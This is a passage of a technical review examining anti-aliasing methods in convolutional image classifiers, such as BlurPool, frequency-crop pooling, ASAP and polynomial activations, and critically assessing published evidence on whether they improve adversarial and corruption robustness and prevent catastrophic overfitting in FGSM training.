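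Their remedy, aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling (ASAP), multiplies the spectrum by a smooth curve called a Hamming window before the crop. Along one axis, with zero frequency in the middle at $n = N/2$, the window is

$$H(n) = \alpha - (1-\alpha)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{N}\right), \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{25}{46}.$$

Multiplying by this window is equivalent to convolving the map with the three weights 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23, which are close to Zhang's $[1, 2, 1]/4$. ASAP is therefore roughly the small BlurPool filter followed by a perfect crop.

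The table shows how four methods downsample the edge 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, assuming the row wraps around at its ends.

| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Subsampling alone | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Blur $[1, 2, 1]/4$, then subsampling | 0.25, 0, 0.75, 1 |
| Frequency crop | 0.25, −0.10, 0.75, 1.10 |
| ASAP | 0.28, −0.02, 0.72, 1.02 |

The crop overshoots by 0.10 on both sides of the edge, and ASAP reduces this to 0.02. But ASAP also lowers the contrast of waves that would not have aliased, reducing frequency 1 in a row of eight to 87% of its strength. With the window spread over the full spectrum, waves at the cut-off still have 54% of their strength, so the step in the spectrum is about half as high as before.

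Repeated downsampling with the window also moved a test image slightly to one side. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper attribute the drift to numerical instability in PyTorch's two-dimensional Fourier transform, which processes one axis and then the other. They correct it by transposing the map before every second transform.

They also measured aliasing on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Max pooling scored 0.26 and plain striding 0.17. FrequencyLowCut pooling and ASAP scored zero, which follows from how the two methods work. A second measure compared the power spectra before and after downsampling, but its scores varied too much to rank the methods, with standard deviations all above 18,000. Max pooling scored 174, ASAP 185 and FrequencyLowCut pooling 240, where a lower score means a spectrum closer to the original.

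### Why filtering at the stride is not enough

A network with a perfect filter at every stride still has some aliasing, because a ReLU can create frequencies too high for the feature map's own grid to represent.

A ReLU turns a pure cosine into a wave with sharp corners. On a continuous signal, this adds components at every even multiple of the original frequency. Those at two, four and six times the frequency have 21%, 4% and 2% of the original amplitude. On eight pixels, a cosine of frequency 3 becomes 1, 0, 0, 0.71, 0, 0.71, 0, 0. The component at twice its frequency should have 6 cycles, but eight pixels can represent at most 4, so it appears as a wave of frequency 2 with a quarter of the original amplitude. This aliasing occurs without any stride, and a dense maximum has the same problem.

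This also explains a limit of its method that *Frequency Pooling* reports. With one frequency crop, the output shifts along with the image, but with a stack of several it may not. After the first crop, a one-pixel shift of the image is a half-pixel shift of the feature map. A ReLU acts only at the pixel positions, so it can give a different result when the peaks of a wave fall between pixels.

Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, in *Alias-Free Convnets*, describe a partial solution that Karras and colleagues developed for image generators:

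1. Upsample the feature map to a finer grid.
2. Apply the ReLU there.
3. Remove everything that the original grid cannot hold.
4. Return to the original grid.

The finer grid can represent more of the new frequencies, so fewer of them alias. Some always alias, because a ReLU creates arbitrarily high frequencies. Doubling the resolution in each dimension means applying every activation at four times as many positions.

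### Polynomial activations

Michaeli and colleagues replace the activation function with a polynomial, which creates only a limited range of new frequencies. This makes it possible to remove the aliasing completely.

Let $B$ be the highest frequency that the original grid can represent. Upsampling by a factor $U$ raises this limit to $UB$. A polynomial of degree $d$ creates frequencies up to $dB$, and any frequency $f$ above the new limit folds back to $2UB - f$, so the lowest possible alias is at $(2U - d)B$. If $U$ is at least $(d+1)/2$, all aliases stay at or above $B$, and a low-pass filter can remove them before the map returns to its original size.

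For degree 2, a factor of 1.5 is enough, and their network uses 2. It is based on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional architecture. Every channel has its own trainable polynomial $a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2$, which initially approximates GELU, the smooth relative of the ReLU used in the original. Frequency crops replace the filters at the strides. The normalisation layers also had to change, because dividing every pixel by a different number is another nonlinear step that creates new frequencies. The new version divides the whole layer by one number, which slightly lowers accuracy. Polynomials can also make training unstable, and the scale of the activations needed careful tuning.

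The first layer of ConvNeXt has a stride of 4 and no activation before it, so a filter there would only blur the input image. Michaeli and colleagues add an activation before this layer that multiplies the image by a copy of itself with the top quarter of its frequencies removed. The product contains frequencies up to $1.75B$, which fold back no lower than $0.25B$. The filter for a stride of 4 cuts off at $0.25B$, so it removes these folded frequencies.

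This activation allows fine detail to affect the output without aliasing. Squaring a wave always produces a constant as well as a faster wave, so fine stripes add a low-frequency component even if the filter then removes the stripes themselves. An attacker could also use fine detail to change the output this way.

With ideal filters and circular padding, the network's output does not change when the image shifts by any fraction of a pixel. Invariance to whole-pixel shifts is easier to achieve and does not require anti-aliasing. Chaman and Dokmanić choose the subsampling grid based on the feature map's content, so the grid moves with the image. Their networks are perfectly invariant to whole-pixel circular shifts but still alias, so this invariance does not prove that a network is free of aliasing.

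### A blur rule and the quantile ReLU

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba keep the ReLU but filter as if it were its degree-4 polynomial approximation. They first blur the map to keep only frequencies up to $B/L$, then upsample it by $U$. A degree-4 polynomial creates frequencies up to $4B/L$, which fit on the finer grid if $UL \ge 4$. They choose $U = 2$, which requires $L = 2$, so the blur at every ReLU aims to remove the upper half of the frequencies along each axis.

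Max pooling lacks such an approximation, so they treat it as irregular sampling that keeps one value from each $K \times K$ window. By this argument, which they describe as a heuristic, the layer should blur to $B/K$ before the dense maximum and again before subsampling.

The filters actually used have only three to seven weights, and the shortest are applied to the smallest feature maps. Filters this short let some high frequencies through and weaken some useful low ones.

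An attacker can also choose inputs with unusually strong high frequencies, for which even a small share of aliasing may be large compared with the true low-frequency signal. To limit how much a ReLU can change its input, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba add the quantile ReLU:

$$\mathrm{QReLU}_q(Z) = \max\big(Z + \max(-Z_q,\, 0),\; 0\big).$$

Here $Z$ is one channel of a feature map, and $Z_q$ is the value below which a share $q$ of its entries lies. The paper uses $q = 0.4$. If more than 40% of the entries are negative, the layer raises the whole channel until about 60% of them are no longer negative.

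This changes much more than the aliasing. For a channel with the values −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, an ordinary ReLU outputs five zeros, which later layers can use as a sign that a feature is absent. The quantile ReLU adds 3.4 to every value and outputs 0, 0, 0.4, 1.4, 2.4. The layer adds back whatever is subtracted evenly from the channel, so a perturbation that works by lowering the whole channel evenly would have no effect, whether or not it used aliasing. The function is also closer to linear because it sets fewer values to zero. If a network becomes more robust with this layer, less aliasing is only one of several possible reasons.

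Treating all five blocks of a network in this way usually added 10% to 30% to the training time, and 60% in one case. It also lowered accuracy on unperturbed images. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 87.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.6% to 48.5% on TinyImageNet. Blurring only the input image with $[1, 4, 6, 4, 1]$ reduced it less, to 90.8% and 64.3%. Repeated filtering and the quantile ReLU inside the network therefore remove far more useful information than a single blur at the start.

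### The methods compared

| Method | Aliasing that remains | Main cost | Useful detail lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurPool | Some at each treated stride; often all of it at the first | Up to about 12% more time per forward pass in a VGG | Weakens waves below the cut-off as well |
| Adaptive blur | Depends on the predicted filters | An extra convolutional block per stride | Less in smooth areas |
| Wavelet pooling | As much as average pooling for the Haar wavelet | A short filter | The three detail maps |
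| Frequency Pooling, FrequencyLowCut pooling | None at the stride, apart from the boundary wave | Two Fourier transforms per map | Everything above the cut-off; ringing near edges |
| ASAP | As for the frequency crop | Slightly more than the crop | Everything above the cut-off; some contrast below it |
| Upsampling around the ReLU | Some from the ReLU | Four times as many positions per activation | Little beyond what the original grid cannot hold |
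| Polynomial activations with frequency crops | None, with ideal filters and circular padding | Upsampling and careful tuning | Everything above the cut-off at each stride |
| Blur rule with quantile ReLU | Some, because the filters are short | Usually 10% to 30% more training time | Much of the upper spectrum; the overall level of many channels |

Among the methods that alter only the stride, the frequency crop comes closest to changing only the aliasing, since it leaves waves below the cut-off as they were. But it also removes the high-frequency information from every channel. A plain stride keeps some of this information, folded into lower frequencies, and later layers can sometimes recover it by comparing channels.

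## Does removing aliasing make a normally trained network more robust?

The frequency crop allows a cleaner test than the other methods do. Grabinski and colleagues put FrequencyLowCut pooling into a PreAct ResNet-18, trained it on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, and compared it with the standard network.

| Test | Standard network | FrequencyLowCut pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.08% | 94.66% |
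| PGD, ℓ∞ limit 1/255 | 7.15% | 10.00% |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | 6.68% | 11.27% |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 34.08% | 34.65% |
| Common corruptions | 74.38% | 74.70% |

Both networks misclassify at least nine in ten images even when each colour value can change by at most one step (1/255). Grabinski and colleagues call the gain marginal and conclude that removing aliasing alone does not make a network robust. They attribute the remaining vulnerability to the very high-dimensional decision spaces of convolutional networks.

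The FGSM row overestimates robust accuracy at 8/255 by at least 24 points in both networks. Every perturbation within 1/255 is also within 8/255, so the true robust accuracy at 8/255 cannot be higher than the 7% and 10% measured with PGD at 1/255. One large step is a poor attack on a normally trained network, and several of the more impressive results below come from one-step attacks.

When Grabinski and colleagues shifted the images, the standard network kept its prediction 86% of the time and the network with FrequencyLowCut pooling did so 94% of the time. (BlurPool did no better than the standard network, perhaps because CIFAR-10 images are small.) Removing the aliasing thus eliminated more than half of the changed predictions, but it barely protected the network against attacks. Aliasing at the strides therefore can't be necessary for attacks of this size, although the ReLUs in this network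 still cause aliasing.

### The stronger claim for ASAP

Grabinski and colleagues make a stronger claim in their later paper on ASAP, which adds a smooth window to the same frequency crop. They report that networks with ASAP are "natively" more robust, meaning without adversarial training. The table gives their ImageNet results at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, with the standard network before each arrow and the ASAP network after it. APGD is the adaptive version of PGD that AutoAttack uses.

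| Network | Clean | FGSM | APGD | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.6% → 69.5% | 21.2% → 36.4% | 0.01% → 0.31% | 34.4% → 40.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% → 77.1% | 36.0% → 57.7% | 0.07% → 0.67% | 40.8% → 50.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3% → 78.1% | 38.7% → 59.6% | 0.04% → 1.32% | 46.1% → 53.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 78.3% → 79.7% | 37.7% → 53.4% | 0.28% → 0.61% | 45.2% → 49.0% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.4% → 66.8% | 14.3% → 25.6% | 0.00% → 0.29% | 34.1% → 35.1% |

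Under APGD, the accuracy of ResNet-50 rises almost tenfold, or by six correct images in a thousand. The ASAP paper calls its gains under attack significant, whereas the earlier paper called a gain of three points marginal. The two papers therefore disagree more in wording than in measurement, at least under a multi-step attack.

The APGD column is also a weak test, because every network fails at this perturbation limit. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so a perturbation with the same ℓ∞ size can be seven times as long in ℓ2. A smaller limit, at which the standard network still classified a third of the images correctly, would have been more informative.

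Accuracy under FGSM rises by 11 to 22 points, but APGD finds a harmful perturbation of the same size for almost all of the images where FGSM fails to find one. Without the APGD results, the table would look like strong evidence for the aliasing hypothesis.

Even the FGSM and corruption gains may not come from the pooling layer. The standard networks are pretrained models from PyTorch, while Grabinski and colleagues trained the others, one per architecture. They followed the original recipes, but MobileNet-v2 lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy, which is a reason to doubt that the training matched.

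The CIFAR-10 experiments in the ASAP paper are better controlled, because every version was trained five times with the same settings. Compared with the standard networks, ASAP raised accuracy under APGD by 1.9 to 2.7 points in three architectures and lowered it by 0.8 points in PreAct ResNet-18. The perturbation size is missing from the results table, but the attack appears to have been much weaker than the one in the FrequencyLowCut paper, since accuracies were 66% to 78%.

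These runs also include plain FrequencyLowCut pooling in PreAct ResNet-18, the combination that gained 2.9 points under PGD in the earlier paper. Here it lost 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of about 2 between runs. Since the effect changed sign between two experiments by much the same group, it is probably small, or at least depends heavily on how the network is trained and attacked.

### Filtering around every ReLU

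Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba report far larger gains. They add filters around every ReLU and pooling layer, not just at the strides, and use a quantile ReLU, which raises a channel's values until most are no longer negative. They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-50 this way on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 × 64 pixels, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at limits of ε = 2, 4 and 8, presumably in units of 1/255.

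Their control is the standard network with a single blur of the input image. The table gives accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack.

| Dataset and network | Version | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Standard | 93.63% | 11.73% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
| | Input blur | 90.80% | 29.66% | 3.97% | 0.03% |
| | Fully anti-aliased | 87.44% | 61.67% | 25.71% | 5.65% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | Standard | 86.48% | 30.58% | 3.36% | 0.03% |
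| | Input blur | 81.61% | 39.86% | 10.54% | 0.35% |
| | Fully anti-aliased | 83.13% | 54.75% | 22.27% | 1.84% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | Standard | 66.61% | 4.04% | 0.36% | 0.01% |
| | Input blur | 64.33% | 4.19% | 0.23% | 0.00% |
| | Fully anti-aliased | 48.53% | 21.83% | 4.55% | 0.34% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-11 | Standard | 54.97% | 4.23% | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| | Input blur | 50.15% | 3.60% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
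| | Fully anti-aliased | 39.52% | 14.01% | 2.20% | 0.09% |

On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of ε = 2 does as much damage to the standard ResNet-50 as one two to four times as large does to the anti-aliased version. For VGG-11, the factor is below two. The anti-aliased networks therefore withstand somewhat larger perturbations, but they still fail at ε = 8, the usual benchmark for CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same experiments kept 42% accuracy at ε = 8.

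On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, the blur control accounts for 18 of the 50 points that ResNet-50 gains and 9 of the 24 that VGG-11 gains. Blurring also leaves less for the first strides to alias, so this effect is not purely due to lost detail. On TinyImageNet, the blur makes practically no difference.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba take the blurred control's weak result as support for their more careful filtering. That inference is shaky for ResNet-50, because the anti-aliased version also loses far more clean accuracy than the blurred one. The control should have used a blur strong enough to reduce clean accuracy by the same amount.

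On CIFAR-10, the anti-aliased VGG-11 is more accurate than the blurred one, by 1.5 points on clean images and by 15 points at ε = 2. Its advantage at ε = 2 therefore can't be explained by giving up more clean accuracy, and I think this is the best evidence in these experiments that the filters inside the network matter.

The ablation supports the same conclusion. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba tested the blurring filters and the quantile ReLU separately at ε = 2. In VGG-11, the filters alone were about as good as the full method. In ResNet-50, the filters alone did much worse than the full method, and the quantile ReLU did little by itself but added a great deal when combined with them. The headline gain from 12% to 62% therefore depends on the quantile ReLU, which changes much more than the aliasing.

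They also varied how many of a network's five blocks to treat, starting from the input. Treating two or three blocks was enough to get nearly all of the robustness in every case but one (ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet under PGD), and treating the fifth never helped. Ribeiro and Schön found the most aliasing in the last layers, so if that aliasing helped attackers much, filtering it out should have improved robustness. Filtering the early blocks is also most similar to blurring the image.

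The paper also tests ℓ2 attacks, with limits again listed as 2, 4 and 8. The unit is unclear, since an ℓ2 size of 2/255 would hardly disturb any network and an ℓ2 size of 2 is four times the common limit on CIFAR-10. At the largest setting, the anti-aliased networks kept 4% to 14% accuracy, compared with 0.1% to 6% under ℓ∞. This difference is in the expected direction, because aliasing should help an attacker more under ℓ2, as the eight-pixel example showed. But the two kinds of attack have no common scale, so the comparison is weak evidence.

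### Were the attacks strong enough?

Gradient masking can make a network appear robust when harmful perturbations exist but the attack's gradients are too uninformative to find them. Many proposed defences have failed because of it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that gradient masking is not a concern here because their layers are differentiable and behave identically in training and testing, and because the network would not have trained properly with bad gradients.

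The argument does not work, because training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, while an attack uses the gradient with respect to the image, which has to stay useful over the whole distance the perturbation may cover. The networks that collapse during FGSM training are a counterexample, since they are also differentiable and train well.

The quantile ReLU could plausibly cause this kind of problem. The amount it adds to a channel depends on one value, the 40% quantile, so the gradient of that amount passes through only the one or two entries that determine the quantile. After a finite step, other entries may determine it. If so, the gradient computed at the starting point is correct there but inaccurate a short distance away.

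The gap between one-step and multi-step attacks gives some indication. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Version | FGSM, ε = 2 | PGD, ε = 2 | FGSM, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.83% | 11.73% | 26.83% | 0.00% |
| Fully anti-aliased | 70.53% | 61.67% | 39.81% | 5.65% |

At ε = 8, FGSM overstates the anti-aliased network's robustness by at least 34 points. The standard network has a gap of 27 points, so a large gap is not unique to the anti-aliased network. At ε = 2, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 9, as we would expect if the anti-aliased network were smoother close to each image.

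Results from one-step attacks are unreliable, however. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba stress that their anti-aliased networks beat adversarially trained ones in three of four settings under the ℓ2 version of FGSM, a one-step attack. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the anti-aliased network scores 64% and the adversarially trained one 46%, but under 20 steps of PGD the scores are 14% and 22%, respectively.

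It is unclear whether 20 PGD steps are enough. PGD brings accuracy close to zero at ε = 8, so the gradients are of some use and complete masking is unlikely. But the evaluation does not include AutoAttack, which contains APGD and Square Attack, a method that places coloured squares on the image and needs no gradients. If a gradient-free attack succeeded where PGD failed, that would be direct evidence of masking. Until someone runs these tests, 61.67% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the true figure could be much lower.

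### Smoothing the image and leaving the strides alone

If smoothing alone makes networks more robust, some of the gains above may not come from removing aliasing. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) tests a preprocessor that leaves the network's downsampling unchanged. The preprocessor applies a bilateral filter to each image several times, in both training and testing, and can also add random noise. The filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are nearby and similar in brightness or colour. This smooths flat areas and mostly keeps edges sharp.

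The table shows results for an EfficientNet-B0 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. The ℓ∞ limit is about 8/255 and the ℓ2 limit is 0.51. The EoT column is for an attack that averages gradients over many random draws of the noise.

| Preprocessing | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | EoT attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
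| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |

The filter alone adds about 11 points under ℓ2 and almost nothing under ℓ∞. FrequencyLowCut pooling gained less than 5 points at nearly the same ℓ2 limit, although the networks differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, a gain of that size does not require changing the strides.

The filter has the same weakness as the input blur as a control for aliasing, because it also removes fine texture that might otherwise have aliased. Noise is a better control because it adds high frequencies instead of removing them. Every stride in the noisy network still aliases, yet that network is far more robust than the filtered one. Its measured robustness depends heavily on the attack, with 25.5% accuracy under the ordinary ℓ∞ attack and 12.0% when the attack averages the gradients.

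Stalder and colleagues suspect that the bilateral filter itself causes some gradient masking, so they designed an attack to get around the masking. In a test on ten ImageNet classes, the filter still raised accuracy under this attack from 16% to 31%. This is not very strong evidence that the filter makes the network more robust, because the new attack was weaker than the ordinary one on the network without preprocessing, leaving 16% accuracy rather than 11%.

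### Random noise

Random noise is the case in which anti-aliasing should help most reliably, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose every pixel receives independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Keeping every second row and column leaves the variance of the remaining pixels at $\sigma^2$, because subsampling folds the noise from all frequencies into the smaller map. If a filter $K$ comes first, the variance becomes

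$$\sigma^2 \sum_{a,b} K[a,b]^2.$$

A perfect low-pass filter for a stride of 2 keeps a quarter of the frequencies and hence a quarter of the variance. Averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels also keeps a quarter of the variance. The blur $[1, 2, 1]/4$ along both axes keeps only 14%, because it also weakens low frequencies.

None of this carries over to adversarial perturbations. A perfect filter removes three quarters of the noise power because that power is spread evenly across frequencies, but an attacker can put the entire perturbation into frequencies that the filter passes.

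Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) prove general versions of these results in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*. For low-pass filters whose width grows with the kernel size $k$, the noise power that gets through falls at least as fast as $1/k^2$. With proper filtering before downsampling by a factor $s$, it falls as $1/s^2$. The theorems assume that the kernel is low-pass, but a learned kernel may not be.

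They also ran a controlled experiment that comes close to isolating the filter's effect. They replaced the max-pooling layer near the input of a standard ResNet-50 with average pooling or plain subsampling, trained each version on five small datasets, and tested it on images with Gaussian noise.

| Dataset | Max pooling | Plain subsampling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
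| Caltech-101 | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Average pooling differs from plain subsampling only in that it blurs first. It did better than plain subsampling on all five datasets, by 18 points on aircraft and by about one point on birds, which is within the spread between runs. Max pooling performed much like plain subsampling. Kim and colleagues explain that the maximum of several noisy values tends to be too high, whereas errors in an average partly cancel.

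Their other main result is less convincing. They ranked 1,174 pretrained models by accuracy with and without noise, and found that Vision Transformers with larger patches, which act as larger kernels in the first layer, ranked higher under noise. One model with patches of 32 pixels climbed 506 places, and its counterpart with patches of 16 climbed 375. But noise lowered their accuracy by nearly the same amount, 16.5 and 16.9 points respectively, and the model with smaller patches was more accurate both with and without noise.

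### Corrupted photographs

ImageNet-C tests networks on 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. The usual score is a network's total error on a corruption as a percentage of the total error of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, so lower is better. Vasconcelos and colleagues report a mean score of 76.7 for a published ResNet-50, 73.4 for BlurPool and 70.0 for their own design, which blurs at every stride except the one in the first convolution.

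Compared with the published network, their design improved most on fog, where the score fell from 66 to 50. It also improved by 12 or 13 points on each type of noise, but did worse on motion blur (82 instead of 78) and pixelation (81 instead of 77).

The gain on fog is suspicious because fog mainly adds gradual changes in brightness across the image, and filters that suppress high frequencies have no obvious way to help with those. A difference in training code is a likelier explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues also list a network with a smoother activation function, Swish, and no anti-aliasing filters. It scores 51 on fog and 80 on pixelation, almost the same as their anti-aliased design.

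A fairer comparison is between a network with the filters and one without, both trained for 180 epochs with the same type of random augmentation.

| Corruption | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 60 | 59 |
| Shot noise | 58 | 58 |
| Impulse noise | 60 | 61 |
| Glass blur | 90 | 84 |
| Fog | 44 | 41 |
| Pixelation | 86 | 82 |
| Mean of all 15 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

The mean now improves by about 2 points instead of 7, and some of that improvement is general, since the network's error on clean images also fell from 22.8% to 21.6%. Removing aliasing no longer helps against random noise. Augmentation may already have made both networks robust to noise, or the unfiltered first layer may let it through.

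The ASAP results follow a similar pattern. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1 to 10 points on ImageNet, where the standard networks came from elsewhere, but only by 0.2 to 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, where all versions shared one training recipe. Nearly all of the gain came from the frequency crop, and the smooth window that distinguishes ASAP from FrequencyLowCut pooling added at most 0.6 points on either dataset.

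### One frequency band at a time

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested where in the spectrum the filters help by dividing the frequencies of the test images into 16 bands and deleting one band at a time. All their networks lost the most accuracy when low frequencies were missing. The anti-aliased network was more accurate than the standard one whichever band was missing, and the same held with 8 or 32 bands. Data augmentation without the filters improved accuracy only when the lowest frequencies were missing and reduced it when other bands were missing, especially middle ones.

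The anti-aliased network was already ahead with all frequencies present, at 77.76% compared with 77.36%. A network that is slightly better overall would show much the same curve, and such an even improvement does not look like the removal of one weak spot.

The experiment also measures a network's reliance on a frequency band rather than its sensitivity to Fourier directions. It deletes the information in a band, whereas Tsuzuku and Sato add stripes. A network can rely little on a band and still react strongly to stripes added in it.

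## What does alias-free downsampling add to adversarial training?

FrequencyLowCut pooling raised the robust accuracy of normally trained networks by at most a few points. It matters much more in networks trained on FGSM examples, where it can determine whether the training works at all.

### How one-step training fails

FGSM training lowers the loss only at the end of one full-sized step and ignores the points in between. Suppose the loss at a fraction $t$ of that step is

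$$L(t) = L(0) + 4c\,t(1-t).$$

At $t = 1$ the loss is the same as on the clean image, so there is nothing for training to correct. Halfway along, the loss is higher by $c$, which may be enough to change the prediction. PGD can find such points because its steps are smaller.

The PRN-18 that Grabinski and colleagues trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this. It correctly classified 90.81% of clean images and 90.37% of FGSM images, but none under AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit of 8/255. At 1/255, it still classified 53% correctly under AutoAttack, while their normally trained network classified 7% correctly under PGD, a weaker attack. FGSM training therefore made the network more robust to very small perturbations, but the network still failed against AutoAttack at larger ones.

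*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a more direct sign of a distorted loss. For some training images, the FGSM step lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these "abnormal" examples appear before the collapse, so they can serve as an early warning.

Aliasing is a suspected cause of the network's collapse because it rises sharply when the collapse happens, as described in an earlier section. Grabinski and colleagues also argue that aliasing can make a network respond to local, unrelated pixel changes as if the whole image had changed. In principle, a network could learn to recognise FGSM's pattern from the fine detail that each stride folds into low frequencies, without becoming robust to anything else.

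### FrequencyLowCut pooling on CIFAR-10

Grabinski and colleagues trained two architectures with FGSM at 8/255 and changed only the pooling, apart from one control with early stopping.

| Version | PRN-18, clean | PRN-18, FGSM | PRN-18, AutoAttack | WRN-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strides | 90.81% | 90.37% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| Ordinary strides, early stopping | 82.88% | 61.71% | 3.76% | 28.54% |
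| BlurPool | 86.24% | 78.36% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Adaptive blur | 90.35% | 77.39% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.02% | 64.16% | 5.92% | 0.00% |
| FrequencyLowCut pooling | 84.81% | 58.25% | 36.69% | 38.37% |

FrequencyLowCut pooling is the only pooling method in the table that leaves the network usefully robust. The gain is probably real robustness rather than gradient masking, because PRN-18 scored 38.41% under PGD and only slightly less under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack.

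The early-stopping result for PRN-18 is a poor baseline. Early stopping should return weights from before the collapse, but this network had only 11.82% accuracy under PGD, so training probably stopped too late. An early-stopped PRN-18 in the thesis experiments was far more robust, although the settings may have differed. On WRN-28-10, where early stopping worked better, FrequencyLowCut pooling's advantage shrinks from 33 points to 10.

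The results under PGD are similar on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes. The ordinary network had an accuracy of 1.31%, compared with 27.55% for early stopping and 36.28% for FrequencyLowCut pooling. The AutoAttack score of 49.61% for FrequencyLowCut pooling must be too high, because the network misclassified almost two thirds of the images under PGD. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that AutoAttack is tuned to the CIFAR datasets.

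FrequencyLowCut pooling did not consistently improve robustness to image corruptions. With FGSM training, it raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 71.8% to 76.2% in PRN-18 but lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 75.4% in WRN-28-10.

FrequencyLowCut pooling adds modestly to training time. On one GPU, an epoch of FGSM training took 27.3 seconds for an ordinary PRN-18 and 34.5 seconds with the pooling. PGD training took 115.4 seconds per epoch and reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 40.35%. FGSM training with FrequencyLowCut pooling reached about nine tenths of that accuracy in less than a third of the time. Adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the images, reached 49.43% but took 179.4 seconds per epoch.

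### When the ordinary network does not collapse

Most of the gain from alias-free downsampling on CIFAR-10 comes from avoiding a collapse in robustness. Measuring any other benefit requires a baseline that stays robust.

On CIFAR-100, the ordinary PRN-18 did not collapse in 300 epochs. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 11.13%, compared with 15.40% with FrequencyLowCut pooling. Clean accuracy also rose, from 51.92% to 54.66%, so part of the gain may reflect a generally better classifier. Wavelet pooling, which still aliases, reached 13.76% under AutoAttack and had the highest clean accuracy.

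On ImageNet, Grabinski and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 that used alias-free pooling with published models at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Their FGSM-trained network had a robust accuracy of 27.29% and a clean accuracy of 63.52%. An earlier network by Wong and colleagues, also trained with a fast one-step method, had 26.24% and 55.62%. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with the new schedule, so the pooling may not have caused either gain. Two models trained with slower methods reached robust accuracies of 29.22% and 34.96%. An epoch of FGSM training took 67 minutes with either type of downsampling, so the Fourier transforms added no measurable time at this scale.

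The later ASAP paper weakens the CIFAR-10 result. In it, Grabinski and colleagues trained three networks per version with FGSM and reported the mean and standard deviation under PGD at 8/255.

| Architecture | Ordinary strides | FrequencyLowCut pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.14% ± 14.88 | 32.23% ± 0.68 | 32.65% ± 0.59 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 23.36% ± 16.35 | 29.69% ± 11.81 | 37.62% ± 0.24 |
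| PRN-18 | 32.52% ± 0.35 | 33.15% ± 0.19 | 33.20% ± 0.14 |

This time the ordinary PRN-18 did not collapse in any of its three runs, and the alias-free versions beat it by less than a point. The number of epochs, batch size, learning rates and weight decay match those in the first paper, so something else must determine whether this network collapses.

The large standard deviations suggest that one run failed in each case. For the ordinary ResNet-18, two runs at about 32% and one near zero would give almost exactly the published mean and spread. For FrequencyLowCut pooling in Wide ResNet-50-2, the published figures fit two runs at 36% to 38% and one at 13% to 16%, so it seems that alias-free downsampling can fail too. The first paper claims that the method prevents catastrophic overfitting, but Grabinski's thesis says in one place that it "reduced the risk", which fits these results better.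 ASAP had no such failure in its nine runs.

### Why a sharp cut-off might work where blurs fail

A network can learn to undo a blur if doing so lowers the training loss. The filter $[1, 2, 1]/4$ passes 15% of frequency 3 on an eight-pixel row, so an earlier layer can compensate by amplifying this frequency about sevenfold. Grabinski and colleagues note that even an ideal Gaussian blur never reduces any frequency to exactly zero. A frequency crop sets the frequencies it removes to exactly zero, so no learned weight can restore them.

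Accuracy at the end of training is also a crude measure of partial protection. If a blur delayed the collapse from epoch 180 to epoch 250 of 300, the final network would still score near zero, so the epoch at which each version collapses would be more informative. However, the final scores don't consistently rise as leakage falls. An orthogonal wavelet passes more of the wave at the cut-off than this blur does, yet wavelet pooling kept slightly more robustness than BlurPool in PRN-18.

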